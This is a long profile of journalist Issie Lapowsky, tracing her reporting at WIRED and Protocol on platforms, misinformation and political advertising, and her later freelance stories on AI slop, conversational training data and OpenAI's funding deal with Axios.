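# Issie Lapowsky: career and reporting on technology policy and AI

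## Who is Issie Lapowsky, and what did she report at WIRED?

Issie Lapowsky is an American freelance journalist who reports on technology, politics and society. Her regular outlets include The New York Times, Fast Company, Bloomberg Businessweek and Politico, according to *Issie Lapowsky*, a short biography from the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network named her a Reporter in Residence in January 2026 to cover how AI shapes society and who holds power over it.

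Issie Lapowsky was a senior writer at the technology magazine WIRED and then chief correspondent at Protocol, a technology news publication. According to Omidyar Network, she has taught publishing as an adjunct at New York University and held a research fellowship at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

Her start in journalism is harder to trace. Her Bluesky profile, issielapowsky.bsky.social (2025), lists the business magazine Inc. among the places that have run her work, but gives no dates or job title. Omidyar Network's biography and Tech Policy Press' *Issie Lapowsky* both leave out her first reporting jobs, the date she joined WIRED, and her title at the time. She was writing for the magazine by November 2016. By December 2017 she was a senior writer, the title Brooke Gladstone used for her in On the Media's *Public Comment Is Broken* (2017), a public radio interview.

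In November 2016, a week after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, WIRED published Lapowsky's "Here's How Facebook Actually Won Trump the Presidency". That is a strong causal claim for a headline, and it would have surprised some people following the campaign a few months earlier. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo had called Trump's digital campaign "comically bad" in the title of an August 2016 blog post. *Can Democracy Survive the Internet* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, cites Lapowsky's story right after that post in its endnotes.

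Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, agreed with the headline. "Facebook and Twitter were the reason we won this thing," he told WIRED in a 2016 interview that Fortune (2019) later quoted. Fortune credits Facebook with the bulk of the $250 million that Trump raised online in that election. This is good evidence that fundraising through Facebook paid for much of the campaign, but it doesn't show whether Facebook also changed votes. Parscale was not a neutral judge of how much the digital operation mattered, since he had run it.

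Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter are online services that carry what their users post. A platform's owner writes very little of what appears on it but decides which posts and advertisements to allow, limit or remove. These decisions, usually called content moderation, can matter a great deal to a politician. By 2019, according to Fortune, Trump's campaign had reason to worry that Facebook might stop selling targeted political advertisements, a change of company policy that would have cut into the campaign's fund-raising without any new law. *Looking to the Midterms* (Kreiss and Brooks, 2022) describes the moderation of political speech as a problem that has grown along with political misinformation over the past decade, and the arguments about it as increasingly fierce.

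Lapowsky also wrote about subjects other than platforms in these years. In September 2017 WIRED ran "The Secret History of FEMA", about the origins of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles the US government's response to disasters. Longform's *Issie Lapowsky*, a page from a site that collected long magazine articles, credits the piece to Garrett M. Graff, Lily Hay Newman, Lapowsky, Andy Greenberg and Ashley Feinberg, without specifying what each contributed.

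### The fake comments on net neutrality

In late 2017 she reported on automated text aimed at the government. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was about to repeal its net neutrality rules. These required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, with no paid fast lanes. US law requires an agency to let the public comment before it changes a rule. The proposed repeal drew 22 million comments, compared with nearly 4 million in an earlier round in 2014, when most favoured net neutrality.

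Lapowsky discussed her WIRED story, "How Bots Broke the FCC's Public Comment System", with Gladstone on On the Media. Data scientists had found that only 6% of the comments, about 1.3 million, were unique. She did not treat the duplicates as a scandal in themselves, since advocacy groups write form letters that supporters can send with one click. One such letter, from a site that the comedian John Oliver supported, appeared 2.8 million times.

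About a million other comments were odder. They all followed a single pattern, which the researchers put down to natural language generation, and Lapowsky explained it by comparison with the word game Mad Libs. Someone fills a row of buckets with words and phrases, so that everything in one bucket means roughly the same thing. A program picks one item from each bucket and strings them together. The numbers grow quickly: ten buckets of five phrases each would give 5<sup>10</sup> combinations, nearly ten million comments, no two of them worded alike. (This is much cruder than a modern chatbot, since a program of this kind does not have to learn anything from examples of text.)

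The technique alone did not prove fraud either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports net neutrality, was also giving each of its supporters a slightly different message, and the researchers detected those messages too. Gladstone asked what difference the software makes if a real person stands behind the comment. The million comments, however, carried real people's names and email addresses, which the researchers believed someone had taken from hacked data. Other submissions were plainly junk. Thousands came in under the name "the internet", and some included parts of the script of the animated film *Bee Movie*.

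In her On the Media interview, Lapowsky described generated comments that made up about one in 22 of the total, and said the vast majority still seemed to be form letters from advocacy groups. The show's summary describes an "overwhelming majority" of the comments as automated, but it counts form letters together with bots. Lapowsky worried that the fakes would let the FCC claim it couldn't tell which comments for net neutrality were real, and set them all aside.

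Lapowsky acknowledged that individual comments often got lost anyway, because the FCC had for generations paid most attention to companies, established academics and lawyers. But she said the agency does start to listen when there is a groundswell, as there was the last time. Fake comments can discredit that groundswell. She told Gladstone that confusion over what is real online "has now infiltrated our government rulemaking process", and called that really scary.

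### Cambridge Analytica

In early 2018 Trump made Parscale the manager of his 2020 campaign. Lapowsky covered the appointment for WIRED and discussed it on New York public radio on 1 March, in a segment called "Why Trump Is Betting Big on Facebook Ads for 2020". WNYC's *Issie Lapowsky appears in the following* lists another appearance less than three weeks later, on a programme about Cambridge Analytica.

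Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign and sold psychological profiles of voters. Its Facebook data came from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had built an app that asked people questions about themselves. Under Facebook's rules at the time, as WGBH (2018) explains, the app could also collect where those people's friends lived and worked, their education, their relationship status, and the groups and pages they liked. The friends did not have to use the app themselves, so one questionnaire could reach 50 million profiles (later estimates went as high as 87 million). Kogan had permission to gather this data for research but not to pass it on. When the story broke in March 2018, Facebook suspended both him and the firm.

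The summary of The Takeaway's 19 March programme, *Firm With Trump Camp Ties Obtained Data on 50 Million Facebook Users* (2018), includes the phrase "massive data breach". That is a bit misleading, because Facebook's own rules let Kogan, an academic, collect the data without breaking into anything. He then broke a promise about what he would do with it. Even if he had kept that promise, he would still have had the details of millions of people who had never agreed to take part.

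Whether the profiles helped Trump is much less clear. WGBH calls them "much-hyped" and points out that Texas senator Ted Cruz hired the firm first. Cruz lost the Republican nomination to Trump.

### The profile of Jonathan Albright

Lapowsky's fullest treatment of political misinformation at WIRED was "Shadow Politics: Meet the Digital Sleuth Exposing Fake News", a July 2018 profile of Jonathan Albright, research director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. According to Longform's summary, Albright's research contained "proof of a massive political misinformation campaign", and he was "taking on" the biggest platforms.

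Albright had described the research a few months earlier in an interview with Laura Hazard Owen, Nieman Lab's *News in a disintegrating reality* (2018). He had written his doctorate on news hashtags and was interested in social media as a force for good in events like the Arab Spring. During the 2016 campaign, he noticed unexpected patterns and began collecting data.

After the election he picked out websites that kept publishing unreliable or hyperpartisan news. He used software to copy their contents, then assembled all their links into a network to see where they led. A great many led to YouTube. He called YouTube the centre of that universe, while most of the public argument was about Facebook and Twitter.

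He then searched the same sites for advertising technology, meaning the scripts, cookies and trackers that run in the background while someone reads a page. He reasoned that fake news stories reach people because companies and campaigns can use tracking data to choose whom to show what, and that very few people seek the stories out. If he is right, studies that count visits to fake news sites miss most of what matters. The link map can show how the suppliers of misinformation connect to each other, but not how many people watched a given video or believed it.

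On YouTube, Albright also found almost 80,000 videos that a script had made and uploaded in batches. The script tracked trending topics on Twitter, copied text from related news articles, had a computer voice read it over a slideshow of images from Google, and posted the result with many keywords. Hardly anyone watched the videos, so they could not have earned much from advertising. Albright guessed that somebody wanted to skew YouTube's search suggestions. His guess is sensible, but he did not know who was paying for the videos.

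Accounts that looked fully automated could also have a real person behind them. Working with The Washington Post, Albright identified arguably the five most influential Twitter bots of the last week before the election. The top one belonged to a nearly blind man of almost 70 who used scheduling software to post his own messages more than 1,000 times a day. Albright thought that partly automated accounts like this, with a real person's identity behind them, were often the most dangerous.

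Albright's best-known finding concerned Facebook. In the autumn of 2017, the company's figure for the reach of Russian propaganda counted only the 10 million users who had seen advertisements bought by Russian operatives. The operatives could also write ordinary posts for free and hope that people would share them. Benton Institute's *Russian propaganda may have been shared hundreds of millions of times* summarises what Albright posted about this on 5 October. Facebook had already shut down six pages that Russians ran under names like Blacktivist and Heart of Texas. Albright found that their posts survived in CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned, and he took the last 500 from each page. According to Columbia Magazine's *Socializing with the Kremlin*, users had liked or commented on those 3,000 posts 19 million times and shared them 340 million times.

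The second number needs some caution because it implies about 18 shares for every like or comment, a strange ratio that Columbia Magazine does not explain, and because it counts shares, whereas Facebook's figure counted people. But Albright was right on the main point, and Facebook's own numbers soon showed that the advertisements were a small part of the Russian activity. At the end of October, ahead of congressional hearings on Russian interference, the company disclosed that around 80,000 Russian posts had reached 29 million people directly and 126 million once users passed them on, Fortune (2017) reported.

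These posts were also hard to moderate. Few of those from before the election told people how to vote. Most were inflammatory statements about American politics, apparently meant to divide people and discourage them from voting at all. A moderator who saw one without knowing who ran the page might well have taken it for an ordinary angry opinion.

Albright did not think catching Russians would fix much. He told Owen that Russia was a side effect, and that the deeper cause was a business in which algorithms and advertising money reward whatever spreads. He also complained that the platforms were closing off the data that outsiders need to check on them. He said that CrowdTangle's chief executive and a leader of Facebook's advertising team phoned him the day after he published research from the leftover Facebook data. He thought they were concerned about public relations and shareholders, but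 Owen's interview does not include Facebook's account of the call.

He proposed a new job, "platform editor", for senior people with the authority to step in across a company's teams. He thought such an editor could have stopped posts from the message board 4chan from trending on Google during the Las Vegas shooting. The proposal is slightly at odds with his view that the business model is to blame, and he admitted that the companies had little financial reason to hire such people.

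Albright and Lapowsky discussed his methods on the radio at the start of August 2018, as WNYC's *The Dissemination of Fake News, Smokey Joe's Cafe is Back* (2018) announced. Facebook and Twitter appeared before Congress again a month later. Lapowsky went on WNYC on 6 September to discuss what came out of the hearing, and returned on 20 November with another update on Facebook.

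## What did she cover at Protocol, and how did that job end?

After WIRED, Lapowsky worked at Protocol, a news site about the technology industry that opened on 5 February 2020. Its owner, Robert Allbritton, also owned the political news company Politico and hoped to repeat Politico's success in technology. He expected the site to reach "C-suite kinds of folks", or top executives, according to Washingtonian's *First Look* (2020). Tim Grieve, the executive editor, defined the readership a little more widely, as decision-makers in technology, business and public policy.

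Allbritton wanted to cover people inside Google and Facebook as closely as Politico covered senators. This was hard because technology companies have little incentive to open up, whereas a political reporter can stop a senator in a hallway, and each party has reasons to talk about the other. Digiday's *'Hug them close and punch them in the nose'* takes its title from Allbritton's catchphrase for how Protocol would treat the industry. The staff disagreed about how aggressive the coverage should be. Grieve preferred to help business leaders understand the industry and was less keen on aggressive investigations, some of which he thought were opinionated. Protocol hired two investigative reporters, shelved the plan for their team, and then laid both off.

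Those two were among 13 people laid off in April 2020, eleven weeks after the launch, as the pandemic cut into advertising. Protocol had started with about 35 employees. CJR's *Protocol layoffs raise some troubling questions* (2020) puts the newsroom at about 25, apparently ten of whom were laid off. Joshua Benton (2020), writing for Nieman Lab, found the decision odd because most large media companies were making temporary cuts and Protocol's intended readers still had their jobs. The site recovered for a while. It drew more than 7 million unique visitors in 2020, its president told Digiday, and planned new sections on China, business software and financial technology.

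Lapowsky was at Protocol by March 2021, but her biographies do not give a start date. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists her as a senior reporter at Protocol, while Tech Policy Press and Omidyar Network call her its former chief correspondent. She was probably promoted, since Lawfare's entry describes Protocol as her current job and the other two describe it as a past one.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

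Her best-documented work at Protocol concerns a dispute between Facebook and researchers at New York University (NYU). Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate in computer science, had helped create a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the ads Facebook showed to volunteers who installed it, along with Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?" Enough of these answers can show whom political advertisers are targeting. The team published its findings on a site called Ad Observatory.

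In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the team a formal letter demanding that it stop. When Lapowsky later asked why, Facebook told her that one reason was scraping, the use of software to copy information from web pages. It said the researchers had scraped data from users who had never consented and had published it for anyone to download. The accusation sounded a lot like the Cambridge Analytica affair, which Lapowsky had followed at WIRED.

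Lapowsky told Edelson about the accusation, and Edelson panicked. "If this is true, this is my nightmare," Edelson said. Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs*, published on 19 March 2021, opens with their phone calls, and Lapowsky admits in it that she was partly to blame for the panic.

The "users" turned out to be advertisers. "To Facebook, advertisers are users too, and important ones at that," Lapowsky wrote, in a passage that the education technology writer Stephen Downes quoted. Facebook's rules forbade scraping and publishing an advertiser's data without the advertiser's consent, even if Facebook had already made that data public. The company's complaint was accurate under its own definition of a user, but most people who heard it would not have thought of advertisers.

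The story also looked at how platforms treat academics more generally. Rebekah Tromble, who directs a George Washington University institute on data and democracy, told Lapowsky that the law should protect researchers who scrape data while respecting privacy, as she thought the NYU team did. But she said her institute could not fund tools that rely on scraping because of its obligations to the university and to its own funders.

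On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Mike Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, wrote that the company had warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the extension launched, and had given it 45 days to comply after the October letter. He said the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected some information that was not public. Facebook had also offered the researchers its own data on how advertisers targeted the 2020 election, which he called more comprehensive than theirs, but they had declined it.

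Clark repeated the charge that the extension had collected data about people who had not agreed to it. Lapowsky answered this in a new Protocol story, which David Carroll's *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (2021) quoted at length. She wrote that the charge evoked the worst of Cambridge Analytica but left out what Protocol had reported in March, that these people were advertisers, whose ads are public by definition and whose information Facebook keeps in an archive.

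I think that correction removes most of the force of the consent argument.

Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, unlike the friends whose data Kogan's app collected. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and said Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water". The code did not collect personal posts or information about a volunteer's friends.

Clark's other points are harder to dismiss. The extension did break Facebook's terms, and the company had said so for a year. But his alternative has a serious weakness, because researchers who rely on Facebook's data cannot easily tell what the company has left out. Senator Mark Warner said Ad Observer had exposed political ads missing from the company's public Ad Library, and studying the library alone would not have revealed them.

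Facebook also pointed to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that had fined it $5 billion after Cambridge Analytica. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist and lawyer, replied that the order restricts how Facebook shares information and does not stop users from volunteering their own. Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC to confirm that the excuse was bogus.

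Some critics suspected another motive because Facebook acted hours after Edelson told it that her team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook had been threatening action for months, so the timing doesn't prove much, though it looks bad. Carroll, who drew attention to the timing, was not neutral, since he had taken Cambridge Analytica to court in Britain over his own data. Julia Angwin of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, raised a better point when she told Edelson she was confused that Facebook had not acted against the extension itself. If the extension was the threat to privacy, suspending its makers' accounts was a strange way to stop it.

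### Advertising on abortion and against misinformation

Two of Lapowsky's stories from the summer of 2022 also dealt with advertising. In July she reported on restrictions that Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, placed on ads from abortion-rights groups. A group that can't advertise may still be able to post, but it loses a way to reach people who don't already follow it.

Similar complaints continued after her story. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful content online, published a report with MSI Reproductive Choices, a large provider of abortion and contraception. According to MSI's *Meta and Google restrict access to reproductive health information* (2024), Meta had rejected or removed its ads in Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Nepal, Nigeria and Vietnam. Meta gave vague reasons, such as "sensitive content", which leave an advertiser with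 little idea what to change. MSI's staff in Ghana also found Google's advertising service very restrictive. MSI has an obvious interest here, and we can't tell from its experience alone whether the companies treat other health advertisers any better.

In August, Lapowsky covered an attempt to use advertisements against misinformation. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats such as online manipulation, had joined university psychologists to test "prebunking", which warns people about a misleading technique before they meet it. The researchers made five short videos, each explaining one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies (presenting two choices as the only ones), scapegoating, or personal attacks in place of arguments.

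The videos did not identify which claims were true. One of the researchers told the University of Cambridge that facts are often disputed, and that the method works for anyone who dislikes being manipulated. The effect held for liberals and conservatives, and across education levels. Beth Goldberg, Jigsaw's head of research, told Protocol that it "even worked for people who are very receptive to bullshit", a remark that WARC's *Google's plan to 'inoculate' against disinformation* repeated. Psychologists measure such receptivity by how readily people find meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense.

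In the last of the seven experiments, the videos ran as ordinary ads on YouTube. *‘Prebunking’ on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) reports that YouTube showed them to five million people, of whom one million watched. Within 24 hours, some viewers got a short quiz on spotting the technique. They did about 5% to 10% better on average than a control group that had not seen the videos.

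That is a modest gain, though a small effect can add up across an audience as large as YouTube's. The bigger problem is that someone can recognise scapegoating in a test question and still believe or share the next post that uses it. A quiz taken within a day also can't show whether the effect lasts a month. Prebunking doesn't require YouTube to remove any videos or change what it recommends, so if Albright was right that the business model rewards whatever spreads, the ads don't address the cause.

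Google went ahead anyway, planning a campaign in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic for the end of August to counter hostile stories about Ukrainian refugees. It later showed prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

### The closure

By then Protocol belonged to the German publisher Axel Springer, which had bought it along with Politico in 2021 and placed it under Politico Media Group. On 15 November 2022 the group's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, told staff that Protocol would close. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022), she wrote that management had considered keeping the site as a separate company or merging it into another Axel Springer brand, and had decided that "it did not make sense" to continue it as a standalone business.

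The memo gives little explanation for the closure. Oliver Darcy (2022) reported more in *Protocol, the tech-news focused website, will shutter*, written for CNN. People familiar with the matter told him that Protocol was about to fall well short of its revenue goals again, and that technology companies, a main source of its advertising, were cutting back. The closure affected about 60 employees. The site would stop publishing that Thursday, but its main newsletter, Source Code, would run for several more weeks. Employees would stay on the payroll until 16 December and then qualify for eight weeks of severance pay, and some might find jobs at Politico.

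The decision reversed plans from earlier in 2022, when Protocol's president told Axios that the site was growing and would add 25 positions. Protocol's money problems began before the downturn. A source told Digiday that even before the launch, advertising looked certain to miss its first targets. Allbritton had meant to copy Politico's mix of free news and paid services for professionals, but the managers who announced the 2020 layoffs postponed the paid services. Protocol therefore depended heavily on advertisers early on, which made it vulnerable when they had less to spend.

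It is unclear whether Lapowsky still worked at Protocol when it closed. Her story on the Jigsaw test appeared about three months earlier, so she may well have been among the 60. Neither Axios nor Darcy names the reporters who lost their jobs, and her later biographies do not give the date she left.

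## How did she come to cover AI, and what has she reported about it?

After Protocol, Lapowsky became a freelance journalist. At first she stayed close to the subjects she had covered as a staff writer. In April 2023 she wrote for the business magazine Fast Company about Counterman v. Colorado, a Supreme Court case on stalking and online speech.

Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over about two years to Coles Whalen, a singer who did not know him. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept writing from new accounts. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking. The constitutional right to free speech does not cover "true threats", so the Supreme Court had to decide what prosecutors must prove to punish someone for making one. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Counterman argued that they also had to consider his state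 of mind.

The Court agreed with him in June 2023, by seven votes to two, but set a standard that is fairly easy for prosecutors to meet. They have to show that the speaker was reckless, meaning he knew people might well take his words as threats and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that without a rule like this, people would hold back from lawful speech for fear of misjudging how it sounds. But the rule may also protect a stalker who is deluded enough to think his messages are welcome, because he may be unaware of any risk even though he is just as frightening.

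Lapowsky also wrote a feature for Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West. The feature was about Tiger Global, a New York firm that invests in start-ups around the world.

Her October 2024 WIRED profile of Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, brought her closer to AI. She wrote about his strategy for keeping the United States ahead of China, in which chips were central. Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Sullivan had said in a September 2022 speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that America needed as large a lead as possible. A month later the government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The policy relies on China being unable to build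 the missing parts of the supply chain quickly. It also gives China a strong reason to try, so it may slow China for now but eventually make it more self-sufficient.

AI was still a small part of her output in 2025. On Bluesky (issielapowsky.bsky.social), she posted a New York Times story about a policy that lets prosecutors revisit old prison sentences. California adopted it in 2018 and five more states followed, but almost none of the at least 1,000 people resentenced were women. For Fast Company, she reported on ActBlue, the Democrats' main fundraising service. Trump had given the Justice Department 180 days to report on supposed fraud there, but it missed the deadline.

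Her Politico story of November 2025 is closer to her early work on Trump's Facebook campaign. She wrote that she often heard people complain in 2024 that Democrats had handed too much control to "the quants", who let ad tests and estimates of cost per vote guide strategy. Danielle Butterfield, who runs a Democratic campaign group, thought this obsession with data had paralysed the party.

### Slop and the dead internet

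In May 2025 Lapowsky published *Maybe AI Slop Is Killing the Internet, After All* (Bloomberg, 2025). Slop is low-quality material mass-produced with AI. She began with the dead internet theory, the claim that machines have replaced nearly all human conversation online. A forum user called IlluminatiPirate popularized the theory in 2021 and blamed a secret government plot, which made it easy to dismiss. Fil Menczer, an informatics professor at Indiana University who has tracked bots since the early 2010s, used to think the theory was bunk. He still doesn't take it literally, but he told Lapowsky that he was very worried.

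The story's most concrete evidence comes from researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, who studied more than 100 Facebook pages that each carried dozens of AI images and together had millions of followers. Some pages showed fake photographs of miniature cows and sent people to scam sites that claimed to sell the animals. Others used pictures of log cabins to attract visitors to websites full of ads. Many pages were recognizable by captions copied from one another. The same request for marks for a "first cake" appeared under at least 18 images, each showing a different AI-generated person and cake.

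DiResta and Goldstein went looking for pages like these, so their study doesn't measure how much of Facebook is slop. It is also hard to know how many of the reactions to these pages came from real people. An AI image of Jesus as a crab drew hundreds of thousands of reactions, but the advertising industry has found that generative AI also helps bots imitate human activity.

Years earlier, Albright had found almost 80,000 automated YouTube videos that hardly anyone watched. Lapowsky's story suggests that slop did better because the tools had improved and platforms had begun to recommend posts from accounts that users did not follow, so a page no longer needed its own audience. The more DiResta interacted with slop, the more of it Facebook showed her.

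Some of the material had a political purpose. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that a fake youth organisation in Ghana had used its models to write articles and comments meant to influence the country's 2024 election. Someone did something similar to the FCC in 2017, but had to assemble sets of phrases by hand. Pravda, a Russian disinformation network, published millions of articles on hundreds of new websites, possibly so that AI companies would collect them as training data. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, then found references to those sites in leading chatbots' answers. This shows that the method can work, though it doesn't prove what Pravda intended.

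Lapowsky also described how collecting training data affects the people who publish it. When former president Jimmy Carter died, automated programs sent Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, so many requests for a video of a 1980 debate that its services slowed down. Scraping per website doubled between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, according to Tollbit, which helps publishers charge for scraping and so has an interest in the problem looking large. Some publishers have responded with paywalls or paid deals with AI companies. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that readers may then have to pay for information that used to be free, and that small publishers may get no deal at all.

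Google could make this worse by answering questions with AI summaries above its search results, because people who read the summary may not visit the site it came from. Some publishers blame the summaries for a collapse in their traffic. Google denies this and says many factors affect a site's traffic.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a think tank, predicted from these trends that if real people couldn't earn a living from their websites or get noticed among the slop on social media, they would stop publishing, and that AI models that train on other models' output might then deteriorate. Menczer doubted that it would go so far. He expected people to leave any platform that filled up with rubbish, and technology companies to act before that happened.

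Menczer's argument depends on people noticing the rubbish. Lapowsky ended with one of Facebook's most widely viewed posts of 2024, a picture of a bed with a giant fan in the headboard, which drew about 179,000 reactions. The grille looked slightly warped and other users had posted the same picture, but she could not tell whether it was AI-generated. If an experienced reporter can't tell, ordinary users won't leave because of such pictures. Allen's forecast about the models looks weaker because they have improved a great deal since May 2025, but that improvement doesn't help people whose websites no longer make money.

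### The Omidyar Network residency

On 15 January 2026, Omidyar Network named her a Reporter in Residence, one of nine freelance journalists it would pay for six months of independent reporting. It gave her a broad subject, AI's effects on society and on the use of power (Omidyar Network, 2026). Most of the others had narrower subjects, such as AI in schools or the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley. The announcement lists her North Carolina fellowship and her New York University teaching as past roles, without dates.

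The call for applications offered $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, for a total of $50,000. Publications usually pay freelancers by the story, so slow investigations are a poor way to earn a living. A monthly stipend can fund work that would otherwise not happen.

Omidyar Network, which funds the residency, has its own aims for technology. eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set it up with his wife Pam. In the announcement that opened applications, Omidyar Network (2025) described its mission as bending "the arc of the digital revolution toward shared power, prosperity, and possibility". It has committed more than $1.94 billion to initiatives that share this vision. Alexis Krieg, the director who manages the residency, said the nine reporters would investigate who holds power over AI and whether they use it responsibly. A funder that asks this question probably expects the reporters to find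 at least some irresponsible use.

Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* page states that the reporters "maintain full editorial control and discretion over their work". This is an important protection, because Omidyar cannot kill or rewrite a story it dislikes. But Omidyar still decides who gets the money, and it can choose reporters whose interests already match its own. This probably had little effect on Lapowsky's reporting, since she had been writing about the power of technology companies for nearly a decade before Omidyar paid her to do it.

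Readers need to know about the funding to judge any of this. When Omidyar opened applications for Reporters in Residence, it also launched a Tech Journalism Fund, which gives individual projects $5,000 to $25,000 and requires the published story to credit it. The announcement mentions no such requirement for Reporters in Residence.

### The people who talk for Babel Audio

On 31 March 2026, Bloomberg published her story on Babel Audio, two and a half months into her residency. The company pays strangers $17 an hour or more to record conversations, which it sells as training data.

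Lapowsky's *AI* (2026), in the version that The Australian Financial Review reprinted in April, opens with a video call between a pastor and a woman named Gina. Gina talked about her breakups, her childhood trauma and her father, whom the Vietnam War had permanently changed. The pastor listened, asked questions and suggested that she take better care of herself, perhaps with a day at a spa. Gina told Lapowsky that she was taken aback by how good some of his advice was. The headline mentions lawyers and comedians among the people teaching chatbots to talk. Some of these people play roles, while others vent or confess.

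In a job advertisement, Babel Audio asks for people in the United States who can hold "authentic, natural, and emotionally rich" five-minute video conversations. The work is remote and freelance, and participants choose their own hours. Companies that build voice assistants have good reason to pay for these conversations, because ordinary text contains few of the pauses, interruptions and changes of tone that make speech sound human, and actors reading a script tend to leave them out too.

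The work attracts participants because it is flexible and can be enjoyable. One anonymous reviewer on the employment site Glassdoor described 15-minute talks with strangers about religion, politics and hobbies that could get "surprisingly deep, surprisingly fast". Another complained of too little work each week. Replying to a review titled *Decent gig work for extra Income* (Glassdoor), the company said it was constantly refreshing its projects. A few anonymous reviews can't establish what the job is usually like. At $17 an hour, a 15-minute conversation earns $4.25 if the company pays only for the time spent talking.

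That is not much for an account of someone's childhood trauma in her own voice. The recording could identify her, and once a company has trained a model on it, the company can't easily remove it. Gina chose to take part, unlike the friends whose Facebook details ended up with Cambridge Analytica. But the conversation also covers her father's war, and a participant can't really consent on behalf of everyone she talks about.

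### OpenAI's money at Axios

Lapowsky's most detailed AI story of 2026, *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI*, examines a three-year deal between OpenAI and Axios, a company that publishes news in short newsletters. Columbia Journalism Review published the story on 13 August. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, previously co-founded Politico with partners including Robert Allbritton, the original owner of Protocol.

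OpenAI pays the start-up costs of 13 local Axios newsletters, including staff and technology, and gives Axios employees free use of its business tools. In return, OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free stories. The deal began in January 2025 with newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and expanded to nine more in 2026.

Local newspapers had to pay for buildings and paper as their revenue fell, but VandeHei argues that the journalism itself was relatively cheap, and that a newsroom of one to four reporters might support itself if AI can do everything else. OpenAI has its own reasons to help. By February 2026, its American users were sending ChatGPT a million prompts a week looking for local news, and the chatbot can't report on a town council if no journalist has been there. VandeHei gave Lapowsky a second reason, the company's reputation: "They need some wins."

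Neither company would tell her how much OpenAI is paying or whether Axios has given up the right to sue it. The right to sue matters because The New York Times and other publishers are in court with OpenAI over training data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal*, which relies mostly on her reporting, says a promise not to sue would make the deal something like a settlement.

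Lapowsky asked VandeHei about conflicts of interest, since Axios regularly covers OpenAI. He said that the agreement was "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers could judge the coverage for themselves. She noted that Axios had continued to report damaging allegations against OpenAI, including over teenage suicides. But she also found that it does not mention the deal in its local job advertisements or in most of its stories about OpenAI. Readers can't easily judge a possible bias if nobody tells them about the money. (Her own article ends with a note that the Craig Newmark Center for Journalism Ethics and Security supported it.)

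Some staff were uneasy as well. Holly Moore, the executive editor of Axios Local, said the worry faded once reporters understood that they did not have to use AI in their reporting. But at an event in March, VandeHei had said the company told staff early on that "you don't have a choice". Axios has no union, and it had cut 10% of its staff a few months before the deal.

Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition that represents more than 3,000 newsrooms, objected that a deal like this helps one publisher but not the rest. Each newsroom may do better by taking the money than by suing, even if all of them would do better by holding out together. VandeHei partly agreed and hoped that Congress or the courts would create a general way to pay publishers, but he thought that Axios, which is young and gives most of its work away, was badly placed to fight for one.

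The newsletters have mostly launched in places that already had news coverage. Of the four starting cities, only Huntsville, which has no daily paper, might count as what researchers call a news desert. VandeHei said he had to prove the business in established markets first, but Axios Local, with more than two million subscribers, is not yet profitable. He told Lapowsky that it would be a great success if each city made money within five years. OpenAI's deal lasts three years, so even a newsletter that meets his target may need someone else to cover its losses after the deal ends.

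The most persuasive evidence for the deal is the work of Robert Sanchez, a reporter who got his job in Colorado through it. He writes two newsletters, each twice a week, for two counties that together are larger than Rhode Island. For a story about AI in policing, he had ChatGPT draft a public records request and find the right person to send it to, then checked the draft with a legal filter that Axios had built. When the documents arrived, he used ChatGPT to compare them with his request. Three files were missing, so ChatGPT drafted a second letter, and he had the files by the end of the day.

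The Next Web says this turned a week of administrative work into an afternoon. Lapowsky reports that the missing files came the same day but doesn't estimate the time saved. Still, a reporter who covers two counties alone might easily have overlooked those files. The example also complicates VandeHei's distinction between journalism and everything else, because getting documents from the police is a large part of reporting.

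### Her own statements on AI

Lapowsky rarely gives her own opinion on AI. Her Bluesky posts from April to November 2025 are mostly about politics and her latest stories. She reposted praise from readers of the slop article, including one who thought AI content could hurt publishers even if the dead internet theory was not entirely true.

She was more direct in the article itself. She wrote that tools such as ChatGPT had made the theory look "downright prophetic", and that social media felt weirder and search felt worse. She wrote that technology giants' interests often conflict with their users', and that the companies were speeding up the move to an AI-driven internet "whether the world is ready or not". These are criticisms of how companies use AI now. In her published stories and posts, she has stated no view on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, or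 on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
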